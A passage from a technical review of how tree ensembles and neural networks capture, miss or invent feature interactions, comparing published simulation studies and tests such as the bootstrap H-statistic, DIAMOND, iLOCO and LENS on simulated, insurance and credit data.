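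A forest can also find the right features without finding their interaction. In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) say that a forest captures an interaction if it identifies the features that act through it, and detects the interaction if it also identifies that those two features interact. A feature's importance can show only that an interaction was captured, since it combines main effects and interactions in one number.

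The simulated data had 1,000 people and 100 SNPs, of which two could interact, five had only main effects and 93 had no effect. When the effects were moderate and the variants equally common, one standard importance measure ranked both interacting SNPs among the top seven in almost every run. Most of the other high-ranking SNPs were the five with only main effects. The forest had therefore captured the interaction, but the ranking did not show which SNPs interacted. When the five SNPs with only main effects had stronger effects, they ranked highest.

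The "interaction only" data in this study did not contain a pure interaction, which may explain why the results look more favourable than those of Winham and colleagues. In one version, the risk of disease was 35% for anyone with no copies of the rarer variant at one or both SNPs, and rose to 72% for people with two copies at both. Averaged over the second SNP, the risk was 35% for people with no copies at the first, about 42% for those with one and about 50% for those with two. A tree can use that trend for its first split.

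Wright and colleagues then tried three scores designed to detect pairs. The first measures how much accuracy the forest loses when both features are shuffled together, the second measures how close together the two features appear in the trees, and the third compares the pair's joint importance with the sum of the two features' separate importances. All three ranked the pair of interest low in most settings. With moderate effects, they ranked it higher when the two SNPs had only main effects than when they had only an interaction. The third score did better when the interaction was strong, but still missed the pair when other SNPs had strong main effects. The test was also easier than a real search, because the ranking left out all pairs that included an irrelevant SNP.

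One possible remedy is to use a forest to select a short list of features and then test their interactions with another method. However, this would miss interactions involving any feature that the forest ranked low because its main effect was weak. Wright and colleagues also mention removing the main effects first and searching what remains. This prevents strong main effects from masking an interaction, but an ordinary forest still has no useful first split if the interaction is pure.

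## Trees and neural networks compared on data with known interactions

If tree algorithms create interactions that the data do not have and fit weighted sums poorly, a neural network fitted to the same data should contain fewer false interactions and more of the true ones. Researchers can check this by generating data from a known function, fitting both kinds of model, and comparing the fitted models with that function. In 2022, Liu and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo published a large comparison of this kind.

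### The design of the Wells Fargo study

Liu and colleagues used twelve target functions. Eight have between 5 and 20 features, and the other four are larger versions with 25 or 50 features, of which 10 or 20 are irrelevant. For numerical responses, they added noise with a variance of 1 to the function. For yes-or-no responses, they used the function as the log-odds. They generated data sets of 50,000 and 500,000 rows. For eight of the functions, they repeated the experiment with correlations of 0.25 and 0.5 within blocks of features.

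They compared XGBoost, random forests and feedforward networks with rectified linear units. For each case, they searched for good settings on one data set, then used those settings to fit ten models to ten new data sets. The table gives the models' average squared error on test data for the eight smaller functions, with 500,000 rows, independent features and a numerical response. These errors exclude noise, so a perfect model would score zero.

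| Target function | XGBoost | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.707 |
| Linear and squared terms plus four products | 0.057 | 0.023 | 1.463 |
| Additive, smooth | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.394 |
| Additive, smooth and jumpy | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.340 |
| Mostly smooth, with interactions | 0.163 | 0.101 | 0.240 |
| Jumpy, with one interacting pair | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.216 |
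| Additive index model | 1.588 | 0.396 | 2.771 |
| Complex mixture | 0.605 | 0.302 | 1.319 |

The forest did worst on every function, while XGBoost and the network were each best on some. Small differences in the table mean little, because all ten models share settings from a single search. If that search chose poor settings, all ten would fit poorly, and the variation among them would not show it. With 50,000 rows, for example, the network's error on the complex function fell from 0.70 to 0.22 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.5, although the study found that correlation generally makes fitting harder.

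The tuning also favoured the network. Its accuracy sometimes got worse with the larger sample, so Liu and colleagues tuned it again with wider layers for four functions, including the index model. They do not describe retuning XGBoost or the forests.

### False interactions in a linear function

The linear function is a weighted sum of 20 features with no interactions, so the centred ICE curves of each feature should coincide. Liu and colleagues plotted these curves for two of the features, using models fitted to 500,000 rows. The XGBoost and random forest curves suggested an interaction, but the network's did not. On another function, both tree models also showed signs of an interaction for x₈, which has only a linear main effect. The false interactions worsened as the correlation between features increased.

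Liu and colleagues judged these plots by eye, without setting a threshold for how far apart the curves had to be or counting the false pairs. The prediction errors do give an upper limit on the false interactions. When the target is additive and the features are independent, a model's squared error is the error in its main effects plus the energy of all its false interactions. The false interactions in XGBoost's model therefore had a total energy of at most 0.024. A separate breakdown in the paper gives the model's error as 0.044, but even this is less than 1% of the linear function's variance, which is 5.65 if each feature has a variance of 1. Spread evenly over the 190 pairs, an error of 0.044 would give each false interaction a size of about 0.6% of the function's standard deviation. If a single pair accounted for the whole error, its size would be about 9%.

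The limit for the random forest is much looser, at 12.5% of the variance. Much of that error probably comes from the main effects, because the study found that forests flatten them towards the ends of each feature's range.

Centring can make small errors look large, because the curves usually start at the lowest observed value of the feature, where there are few rows and tree models tend to be inaccurate. If the error there differs between rows, whole curves move apart. XGBoost's largest squared error on the linear function was 1.09, about 25 times its average.

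About three-quarters of XGBoost's error varied from one training set to the next, and the rest was the same on average across the ten models. This breakdown does not separate main effects from interactions, but it suggests that many of the false interactions would change if the model were trained on new data.

Two features of the design sharpened the contrast between trees and networks. First, Liu and colleagues searched XGBoost tree depths from 4 to 9, so they never tried stumps, which cannot produce interactions. Second, a network of rectified linear units can represent a straight line exactly, so a linear function is especially easy for it. On the two curved additive functions in the table, the network's error was about twice XGBoost's on one and four times XGBoost's on the other. The larger error could include more false interactions, but it does not prove that the network had them.

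### True interactions that the random forests missed

To look for missed interactions, Liu and colleagues computed the H-statistic without its denominator on models of the complex function, which begins

log|x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + 1.5x₅| + x₁²x₆ + 1.5x₂x₃x₇ + …

The log term makes x₂ interact with x₄ and x₅. Both pairs scored lower on the random forest than on XGBoost or the network. The forest's score for x₁ and x₇ suggested an interaction, but these variables do not interact because they never occur in the same term.

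These are weak examples of a missed interaction, because x₂ has the smallest weight in the sum. If the features are standard normal, the true sizes of the two interactions are only about 0.06 and 0.05, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The size of the interaction between x₃ and x₄ in the same term is more than 0.4. The score for x₁ and x₇ is also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues compared it only with the other models' scores, not with a threshold.

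The function with four products gives stronger evidence. Its largest interaction is 1.5x₂x₅, but the main effects of x₂ and x₅ have coefficients of only 0.2 and −0.35. These two features were clearly the most important in both XGBoost and the network. In the forest, the top five features had about the same importance, and one of them was x₇, which has a strong main effect and no interactions. The forest's error was also more than 20 times XGBoost's. One would expect both results if weak main effects kept the forest from splitting on x₂ and x₅ early enough.

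Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees were too shallow to include all the necessary features, although the search allowed depths of 10 to 25. They left the forests out of most of their remaining comparisons.

### The dips of the log term

The log term also produced the clearest difference between XGBoost and the network. For any row, changing x₃ eventually brings the weighted sum to zero, where the logarithm drops sharply. The position of this dip depends on the row's other features, so a plot of many centred ICE curves has a wavy pattern below the average curve. The network reproduced this pattern for x₃ and x₄, with both types of response, but XGBoost did not. The network's dips became smaller and rarer as the correlation increased.

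XGBoost had still learned something about these interactions, since its undivided H values for x₂ with x₄ and x₅ were higher than the forest's. Partial dependence averages the sharp dips into a shallow bowl, which a tree ensemble can fit more easily. A pair score can therefore detect an interaction even when the model has missed its shape, so XGBoost might still include these pairs in a list of detected interactions despite its failure on the ICE plots.

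The function's logarithm is undefined when the sum is zero, so Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who reuses the function add a small constant. They also suggest that this singularity may explain why errors on the index model varied so much between the ten fits, with a standard deviation of 1.47 for XGBoost.

The index model's exponential term, 0.35 exp(x₁₁ + 0.25x₁₂ + 0.75x₁₃ + 0.25x₁₄ + 0.5x₁₅), seems a more likely cause. With standard normal features, this term's largest value in 500,000 rows would typically exceed 200, while the log term's lowest value would be only about 12 below its average. A few rows can therefore dominate the squared error, and tree models do badly on such rows because their predictions are flat beyond the range of the training data. This partly explains the gap between 1.588 and 0.396 in the table.

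The yes-or-no version of the index model avoids most of the problem. Liu and colleagues scored it by the probability that a random "yes" row gets a higher prediction than a random "no" row, which a few extreme rows hardly affect. The best achievable score was 0.776. With 500,000 rows, the network reached 0.774 and XGBoost 0.732. With 50,000 rows, the network still scored 0.769, higher than XGBoost did with 500,000. These results are better evidence that XGBoost has trouble with index interactions.

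### Jumps and irrelevant features

Liu and colleagues found that XGBoost was more accurate than the neural network on functions with jumps and sharp turns. On the function with jumps, XGBoost's error was 0.07 and the network's was 0.19 with 50,000 rows. With 500,000 rows and independent features, the network's error was slightly lower. On the 50-feature version, XGBoost still had the lower error with 500,000 rows, at 0.11 compared with 0.26.

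However, this result is mainly about main effects, because all the jumps in the function involve one feature at a time. The only interaction comes from the term 2 max(1, x₆ + x₇), which bends along a slanted line but has no jump. The yes-or-no results for this function are also hard to trust, because at a correlation of 0.5, XGBoost scored 0.890 with 500,000 rows, above the 0.882 that the paper gives as the best achievable value.

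XGBoost handled irrelevant features slightly better than the network, but this difference was also in main effects. For one irrelevant feature in the 50-feature version of the complex function, the network's partial dependence curved slightly when it should have been flat, while XGBoost's was closer to flat. The comparison does not show which model had more false interactions among irrelevant features.

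### Interactions with waves and jumps

Two members of the Wells Fargo team later worked on a smaller study that does include interactions with jumps. *Cross Spline Net and a Unified World* (Hu, Choi and Nair, 2024) compares its own method, TreeNet, with XGBoost and an ordinary network. TreeNet is a network that applies smooth steps to single features and then multiplies the results. The study generated 10,000 rows from each of eight functions and used 7,000 of them to train each model. The 30 features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and only the first six matter. The table gives the test errors for six of the functions. These errors include a noise variance of 1.

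| Target function | XGBoost | Ordinary network | TreeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, continuous | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| Additive, with jumps | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Two-way interactions, continuous | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Two-way interactions, with jumps | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.14 |
| Three-way interactions, continuous | 2.85 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| Three-way interactions, with jumps | 1.21 | 1.92 | 1.44 |

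The interactions with jumps, such as 2·[x₁ > 0]·[x₂ > 0], suit a tree because two splits reproduce them exactly. XGBoost did much better than the ordinary network on these functions, but it did badly on 2 sin(π(x₃ + x₄)), a wave that runs diagonally across the plane. In Hu and colleagues' plots, XGBoost's ICE curves for x₃ and x₄ followed the true curves poorly.

The wave is hard for trees because it depends on a weighted sum and has no main effects, since averaging over either feature cancels it. Without main effects, trees have no useful first split, but that doesn't fully explain the difficulty. In the two-way continuous function, other terms give x₃ and x₄ main effects that can lead the trees to split on them, and XGBoost still missed the wave.

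The ordinary network fit the wave only roughly at this sample size. With 50,000 rows, its error on the three-way continuous function fell to 1.22, while XGBoost's was still 1.97. On the three-way function with jumps, the network nearly matched XGBoost, with an error of 1.15 compared with 1.09, so its weakness on jumps was partly due to a lack of data.

On the continuous additive function, the network's error beyond the noise was about 19% of the function's variance and XGBoost's was less than 2%, in contrast to the results from the linear function in the 2022 study. Hu and colleagues explain that ordinary networks model interactions among many features by default, so they tend to overfit when the target is simple. XGBoost's search also included stumps this time, whereas every network had at least three hidden layers.

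The ICE plots cannot show whether this error consisted of false interactions, because each plot contains a single row's curve and an interaction appears only as a difference between rows. The errors also come from one training set per function, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training sets.

On real data with a strong interaction, the choice of model made little difference. Hu and colleagues fitted all three models to about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC. In each model, the pair with the highest H-statistic was the hour of the day and whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked around noon on days off and at the morning and evening rush hours on working days.

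A more recent comparison suggests that some networks handle jumps well. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tests how closely TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables, and an explainable boosting machine can imitate a decision tree, using 10,000 rows, 15 features and tree depths from 1 to 10. TabPFN imitated the tree more closely across these depths. But a standard explainable boosting machine contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, so it cannot fully represent deeper trees, and its worse result here is little evidence of how XGBoost would do.

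### The right pair with the wrong form

A model can also identify a true interacting pair but get the form of the interaction wrong. Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS, their method for describing interactions, to additive models with interaction terms, support vector machines and XGBoost, with 30 repetitions per setting. XGBoost never learned an interaction that was linear in the feature, and only in isolated cases learned one that was the product of a function of each feature. Its predictions change in steps, and the positions of those steps usually depend on both features.

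The smooth models made the opposite mistake. The support vector machines often learned linear interactions when the true ones were nonlinear, and the additive models sometimes learned a simple product when the truth was more complicated. An analyst can therefore get different forms for the same interaction from different types of model, even when all of them detect the pair.

### False interactions in neural networks

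Gao and Sun provide the most direct evidence on whether false interactions occur only with trees. Their procedure looks for patterns shared by two separately trained models. When no minimum interaction size was set, it returned at least one false pair on additive data in 93% of runs with XGBoost and in every run with a neural network. The table gives the average number of false pairs per run, for independent features and for data in which two features had noisy copies.

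| Features | Possible pairs | XGBoost, independent | XGBoost, with copies | Network, independent | Network, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 435 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 145.8 | 137.4 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 403.2 | 377.7 |

With 50 independent features, the network's lists contained about a third of all possible pairs. But these numbers measure how often a pattern recurs, not how strong it is. The shared patterns were mostly tiny, with a median size of 0.16% of the spread of the predictions for the network and 0.08% for XGBoost. Gao and Sun explain that the network is smooth, so two networks make nearly the same small errors. Two XGBoost models place their steps differently, and fewer of their errors match.

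The order is reversed for single models. Every XGBoost model fitted to additive data had at least one false pair above 2% of the spread. With 50 features, the networks had at least one such pair in about half of the runs with copies.

False interactions occur in both tree ensembles and neural networks, but those in tree ensembles tend to be larger and to vary more between training sets. Those in networks are often too small to matter, although there can be a great many of them.

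The difference also matters when the data contain real interactions. On the benchmark functions F1 to F10, the procedure without a fixed minimum size returned lists that were 24% false with XGBoost and 2% false with the network. The procedure still required each pair to reach a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs in the model. Real interactions raise that typical strength, and this raised the threshold enough to exclude almost all of the network's false pairs but not XGBoost's.

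The comparison covers only one kind of network and one main XGBoost configuration, with trees of depth 6. Shallower trees might have produced fewer false pairs, and a network with a different design might have produced more. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), which compares networks that learn links between features, suggests that unnecessary connections can also reduce a network's accuracy. On one simulated data set with 1,000 training rows, restricting a transformer to the true links between features raised its score from 0.799 to 0.807. With 4,000 rows, the gain was less than half as large. For another network, the restriction gave no clear benefit with more than 1,000 rows.

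## Deciding which reported interactions to keep

A fitted model contains some interaction between nearly every pair of features. With 50 features, almost all 1,225 pairs have interaction scores above zero, and the analyst has to decide where to cut the ranking. Keeping a fixed number of pairs, such as ten, includes false interactions if the target function is additive and misses real ones if it has twenty. Several tests set the cutoff from the data instead. Some compare a pair's score with the scores the same algorithm produces on artificial data, while others use artificial features or a second model trained on different rows.

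### Refitting the model to additive data

Friedman and Popescu compare each score with the values it takes when the data contain no interactions. They generate such data with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit an additive model to the original data, for example by using only trees with two leaves.
2. Shuffle this model's residuals among the rows and add them to its predictions. The sums are the artificial responses.
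3. Train the full model on the artificial responses, with the same settings as before, and compute the same interaction scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, and compare the original score with the scores from the refits.

For yes-or-no outcomes, they draw each artificial response at random, with a probability given by the additive model.

The artificial data keep the original feature values, including their correlations and gaps. They also keep the main effects, which PINT removes when it shuffles the responses. If the learning algorithm turns curved main effects into false interactions, it should therefore do so in the refits too. Friedman and Popescu used ten refits in their artificial example and plotted how far each score exceeded the refits' average, next to the refits' standard deviation.

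Sorokina and colleagues found that this comparison can fail even on the simple additive function x₁² + x₂². They generated five noiseless data sets from it and drew 50 artificial samples for each. In three of the five, the original score was more than three standard deviations from the average artificial score, which wrongly indicated an interaction. Their own method, which compares a full model with a restricted one, found no interaction in any of the five.

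They do not explain the failure. One possible reason is that an additive model of two-leaf trees is a sum of steps, which other trees easily reproduce. The original parabolas are smooth, so a tree model approximates them less well and may create more false interactions than it does in the refits. Five data sets from one function are a small test, but they suggest that the quality of the additive model limits how reliable the bootstrap is.

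### Why refits become expensive

The simplest p-value from B refits is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of refits that score at least as high as the original. It can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.09 for ten refits and 0.01 for 100.

That is not small enough when there are many pairs. If none of 1,225 pairs interacts, about 61 would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Gao and Sun correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the p-values and keeps the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most

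0.05k / (m · c), with c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

Here m is the number of pairs. Under any dependence between the p-values, the procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5%. This rate is the average false discovery proportion over repeated experiments.

For 1,225 pairs, c is about 7.7. To keep three pairs, the third-smallest p-value must be at most 0.000016, and a p-value that small requires about 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun estimate that these would take about five days on one graphics processor, at seven seconds per refit. When they used 100 refits, the correction kept no pair in any of 440 runs.

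An analyst can get smaller p-values by assuming that the refits' scores follow a normal distribution. Gao and Sun tried this with H², but the assumption fits poorly for pairs of irrelevant features, whose H² varies erratically between fits. On data with three true interactions, their procedure returned 74 pairs on average.

### Tests that use one forest or one fitted model

*Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (Mentch and Hooker, 2014) avoids refits by using the variation among a forest's trees. If each tree uses a small random subsample of the rows, the forest's predictions are approximately normal in large samples. The trees also provide estimates of the predictions' variances and covariances, so a formal test requires no further training.

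To test x₁ and x₂ when there is a third feature, they choose a few values of each and compute the prediction Fᵢⱼₖ for every combination. Then they calculate

Fᵢⱼₖ − F̄ᵢ.ₖ − F̄.ⱼₖ + F̄..ₖ,

where a dot marks a feature over whose grid values they average. This is the calculation that gave the non-additive part of the six-cell table, repeated at each value of x₃. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, the result is zero everywhere, apart from sampling error. The test statistic adds up the squared differences, weighted by their estimated variances and covariances, and follows a chi-squared distribution if there is no interaction. With three values per feature, it has 12 degrees of freedom, and a value above 21.03 is significant at the 5% level.

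The test can detect the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃ because it does not average over x₃ first, as partial dependence does. Partial dependence misses this interaction when x₃ has mean zero.

Mentch and Hooker generated 1,000 data sets of 250 rows from x₁ + x₂ with very little noise, and another 1,000 with x₁x₂ added. For two features, the test reported an interaction in 6.5% of the additive data sets and 95% of those with x₁x₂. A standard t-test in a linear model, which assumes the correct form of the interaction, reported an interaction in 5.6% and 100%, respectively. Noise reduces the test's power considerably. With 500 rows from x₁x₂ and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the test found the interaction in only 8.5% of data sets.

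A finer grid helps, but the covariances become hard to estimate beyond about 30 points. Mentch and Hooker therefore compress the differences into a few random combinations, compute a p-value, repeat this many times and average the p-values. With a grid of 100 points, this method raised the power in the noisy example from 8.5% to 30.5%.

They also applied the tests to data on how pollution affects the wood thrush, a North American bird. The statistic for mercury and acid deposition was 41.0, well above the threshold, so the two pollutants interact in the fitted forest. For soil acidity and the other two pollutants together, the averaged p-value was 0.225, which they count as significant because it is below their threshold of 0.485 for the average. That threshold treats the p-values as nearly independent, although they all come from one fitted forest, so this result is less convincing.

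Mentch and Hooker recommend a grid of evenly spaced points in the interior of the data, because deep trees overfit close to training rows, which can look like an interaction, and predict inaccurately near the edges. The test allows for random variation between samples, but not for errors that a forest makes on every sample. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), a review of statistical work on random forests, also describes a later permutation test that randomly swaps trees between two forests.

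Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, propose a test for any kind of model. To test x₁, they compare the prediction f with a version g that has no interactions involving x₁:

g = PD₁ + PD₋₁,

where PD₋₁ is the partial dependence on all the other features together. If x₁ has no interactions, f and g are equal up to a constant and have the same variance. The test uses the identity

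Var(f) − Var(g) = Cov(f + g, f − g).

For each row of a test set, the method multiplies the centred value of f + g by the centred value of f − g. It then divides the average of these products by its standard error, which gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal if there is no interaction. The method needs only one model and no refitting.

In the simulations with random forests and independent features, the false alarm rate stayed near 5%, and 200 to 300 rows were enough to detect the interactions 80% of the time. With dependent features, the false alarm rate for tests of two or three features together rose slightly in larger samples.

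If the analyst selects x₁ and x₂, the test checks for any interaction that involves either feature, not just the one between them. It can also miss strong interactions between correlated features. For (x₁ − x₂)² with normally distributed features of variance 1, the variance of f is 8(1 − ρ)² and that of g is 4(1 + ρ²). These are equal when the correlation ρ is about 0.27, so the test would usually miss the interaction there.

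With enough rows in the test set, the test would detect the tiny false interactions that almost every fitted model contains, because it has no minimum size for an interaction. The theory behind the test requires these false interactions to shrink quickly as the test set grows, which usually means that the training set has to grow faster than the test set.

Welchowski and Edelmann also have a version that uses the observed responses to test whether the interactions improve predictions. On the Boston housing data, interactions involving six features reduced a boosted model's squared error by 5.5%. Du and Linero's model had selected the interaction between the share of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centres, but neither feature was among the six. The two analyses used different models and numbers of rows.

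### Knockoff copies and left-out features

To estimate how many pairs on a list are false, DIAMOND (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*) adds an artificial "knockoff" of every feature to the data. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals but contain no further information about the response. The model trains on both sets, so 50 features become 100.

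A pair that includes a knockoff cannot be a true interaction, so we can estimate how many of the original pairs that score above a cutoff are false from the number of knockoff pairs that do. DIAMOND sets the cutoff to keep the estimated false discovery rate below a target, usually 20%.

This works only if false original pairs score about as high as pairs that include knockoffs. Many interaction scores also include main effects, which the originals have and the knockoffs lack, so false original pairs score too high. DIAMOND first removes the main effects from the scores, a step that Chen and colleagues call distillation. Without distillation, the false discovery rate exceeded the target in their experiments.

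The DIAMOND paper tests the method on the functions F1 to F10 with 30 features, repeating each experiment 20 times. With distillation, the false discovery rate stayed below 20% for every kind of model tested, including tree ensembles and neural networks. It also stayed below 20% when the knockoffs were replaced with copies made by shuffling each feature separately, which the paper treats as invalid knockoffs. But the features in this benchmark are random uniform values with no apparent correlation, so shuffled copies should be nearly valid there. All ten functions also contain interactions, so the benchmark does not show how DIAMOND behaves on additive data.

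iLOCO, which Little, Zheng and Allen introduced in 2025, measures how much predictions suffer when the model has to do without certain features. Let L₁ be the increase in error from leaving out x₁, L₂ the increase from leaving out x₂, and L₁₂ the increase from leaving out both. The sum

L₁ + L₂ − L₁₂

measures the interaction. With squared error and independent features, L₁ and L₂ each include the interaction of x₁ and x₂, but L₁₂ includes it only once. Everything else cancels, so the sum is the energy of the joint effects that involve both features.

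Gao and Sun describe two versions. iLOCO-Split trains new models without the features in question, so it needs more training for every pair. These models' errors differ by chance, which can look like an interaction. iLOCO-MP trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and features, then compares averages over those that lack x₁, x₂ or both. Selecting the models without x₁ also changes how often every other feature occurs among them. Gao and Sun explain that the score is therefore not zero even for additive functions. Increasing the number of small models from 10,000 to 100,000 did not shorten iLOCO-MP's lists of interactions.

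### LENS: replication in a second model

Gao and Sun propose a method called LENS, which keeps an interaction only if a second model, trained on different rows, has the same one at a meaningful strength. It works as follows:

1. Divide the rows into three parts. Train a discovery model on the first part and a confirmation model on the second, using the same algorithm. Keep the third part for evaluation.
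2. For each pair, compute the discovery model's joint partial dependence on a grid and subtract the main effects. The remaining table, r, is the interaction pattern. Its strength, a, is the square root of the interaction energy.
3. For each evaluation row i, compute a similar table hᵢ from the confirmation model. The two features take the grid values, and the others keep the values of that row.
4. Calculate how much of the pattern the confirmation model reproduces:

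   Aᵢ = ⟨r, hᵢ⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩,

   where ⟨r, h⟩ is the average over the grid of the products of matching cells. The average of Aᵢ over the rows is the replication ratio, θ.
5. Test whether the reproduced strength, θa, is above the largest of three limits: 0.25a, 0.25s and 0.02σ. Here s is the typical (root-mean-square) strength of all pairs in the discovery model, and σ is the standard deviation of its predictions.
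6. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to the p-values of all pairs.

If b is the largest limit divided by a, the test statistic for a pair is

Z = √m (θ − b) / SD(Aᵢ),

where m is now the number of evaluation rows. The p-value comes from the normal distribution.

In the six-cell table, the non-additive part has the rows (6.67, −6.67), (6.67, −6.67) and (−13.33, 13.33), with an energy of 88.9. If the confirmation model's non-additive part has the rows (3, −3), (9, −9) and (−12, 12), the average product of matching cells is 80, so the ratio θ is 80/88.9, or 0.90. If its rows are (10, −10), (−10, 10) and (0, 0), the products cancel and θ is zero, although this interaction is also strong.

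The first limit removes strong pairs that barely replicate, and the second removes pairs that are weak compared with the others. The third matters most when the data have no interactions, because all the strengths are then small and the first two limits shrink with them.

Gao and Sun use records of 678,013 French motor insurance policies as an example. The model predicts the logarithm of the claim rate from nine features, which form 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits of the data, σ was 0.591, so the minimum strength was 0.012, or a change of about 1.2% in the claim rate.

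| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by strength | 1 | 5 |
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Limit | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Share reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |

LENS kept the first pair and rejected the second. Most of the first interaction comes from new cars of one brand, B12. Both models predict far more claims for these cars than the main effects of age and brand imply, and the raw data show the same pattern. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

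The interaction with region also comes mainly from new cars, but the two models differ on which regions have higher or lower rates. Each was trained on only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region. Averaged over the five splits, the confirmation models reproduced 90% of the first pattern and 10% of the second.

### The lists that each test returns

Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND, the bootstrap for H², both versions of iLOCO and FAST. For FAST, they chose the number of pairs using the error on held-out rows. The additive data use the function sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈, and the sparse data add three products of other features, with coefficients of 1.5, 1 and 0.75. Both have 50 independent features. F1 to F10 have 30 features. They used 20,000 rows in each data set and 20 repetitions.

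In the table, FDP is the false discovery proportion and power is the share of true pairs that appear on the list. On additive data every pair is false, so the table gives the share of runs that returned any pair.

| Method | Model | Additive: any pair | Sparse: pairs returned | Sparse: FDP | Sparse: power | F1–F10: FDP | F1–F10: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 0.10 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
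| LENS | Neural network | 0.00 | 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 0.90 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 0.65 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| H² with 100 refits | XGBoost | 1.00 | 74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| iLOCO-Split | XGBoost | 0.45 | 399 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| iLOCO-MP | Trees | 1.00 | 488 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| FAST | Boosted additive model | 0.30 | 20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

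LENS was the only method that found all three interactions in the sparse data with almost no false pairs. On F1 to F10, it missed about a third of the true pairs, but many of these are very weak. Among the pairs whose interaction exceeds 2% of the function's standard deviation, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all with the network, while DIAMOND found 45–47%.

Gao and Sun developed LENS, and some of their choices favour it. Their 2% cutoff for weak pairs is also LENS's minimum strength, although LENS keeps its advantage with a 1% cutoff (76–81% compared with 38%). They chose the minimum strength in pilot runs, apparently on the same kinds of data, as the smallest value that gave nearly clean lists, but they ran the other methods using their published procedures.

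DIAMOND's target allows 20% of its list to be false. Its results on the sparse data and F1 to F10 are within that limit, but on additive data the false share far exceeds it. A stricter target of 5% barely changed DIAMOND's lists.

The results for H² depend on the normal approximation and on testing every pair. In 83% of the false pairs H² reported, both features were irrelevant, and Friedman and Popescu would have excluded those features before testing any pairs. The comparison also left out the tests by Mentch and Hooker and by Welchowski and Edelmann, and the restricted models of Sorokina and colleagues.

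Gao and Sun removed one part of LENS at a time to see which mattered. Comparing the two patterns mattered most, as it had on additive data. Without that step, about half of the pairs returned on the sparse data were false. Removing the significance test hardly changed the lists, because there were thousands of evaluation rows and almost every pair was far from its limit.

The minimum strength has a much larger effect. On additive data, a minimum of 1% let through many more false pairs than 2%. Raising the minimum to 5% removed all the false pairs, but with XGBoost it also reduced the share of stronger true pairs found on F1 to F10 from 91% to 64%. Users therefore need to decide how large an interaction must be to matter to them.

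### Insurance and credit data

On real data the true interactions are unknown, so Gao and Sun measured how much each list improved an additive model. On the insurance data, LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs on average, and adding them gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. The 12 strongest pairs from the discovery model alone gave only about 71%, so the test chose better pairs as well as a suitable number of them.

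Eleven pairs were on the list in at least four of the five splits. They included all the interactions that two earlier actuarial studies had identified, although those studies had only two pairs in common.

A short list of pairs was most useful when there was less data. With 20,000 policies per model, LENS kept about seven pairs, and adding these improved the additive model more than adding all 36 did. With this much data, the black box predicted worse than the additive model. With about 184,000 policies per model, adding all 36 pairs gave slightly better predictions than adding only those LENS kept.

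This evaluation suits LENS because each added term keeps the discovery model's pattern and only its size comes from new rows. A real interaction that the discovery model learned poorly would contribute little, even if refitting its pattern could make it useful.

On the two credit data sets, which had 23 features each, the black boxes predicted no better than additive models. On 10,459 credit applications, LENS kept two pairs on average, which did not change the prediction error. On 30,000 credit card holders, it kept about five, which reduced the error slightly in four of the five splits. Adding all 253 pairs made predictions clearly worse on both data sets.

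In the credit data, on average, two lists from different splits shared only 5% of their combined pairs for the credit applications and 21% for the card holders. Gao and Sun consider such low overlap natural when no interaction is strong. A pair that passes the test in one split may well fail it in another, so an analyst should repeat the procedure before relying on a weak pair.

### Errors that replication cannot remove

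Gao and Sun prove that random fitting errors cancel on average when LENS compares two models trained on separate rows. Errors that the algorithm makes on every sample remain, because both models contain them.

The earlier forest for 2x₁ + x₂ is an extreme example. Every three-leaf tree split on x₂ only where x₁ = 1, so the forest contained a false interaction. A second forest would contain the same interaction, and θ would be 1. Its strength is about 23% of the spread of the predictions, far above the 2% minimum, so LENS would keep the pair.

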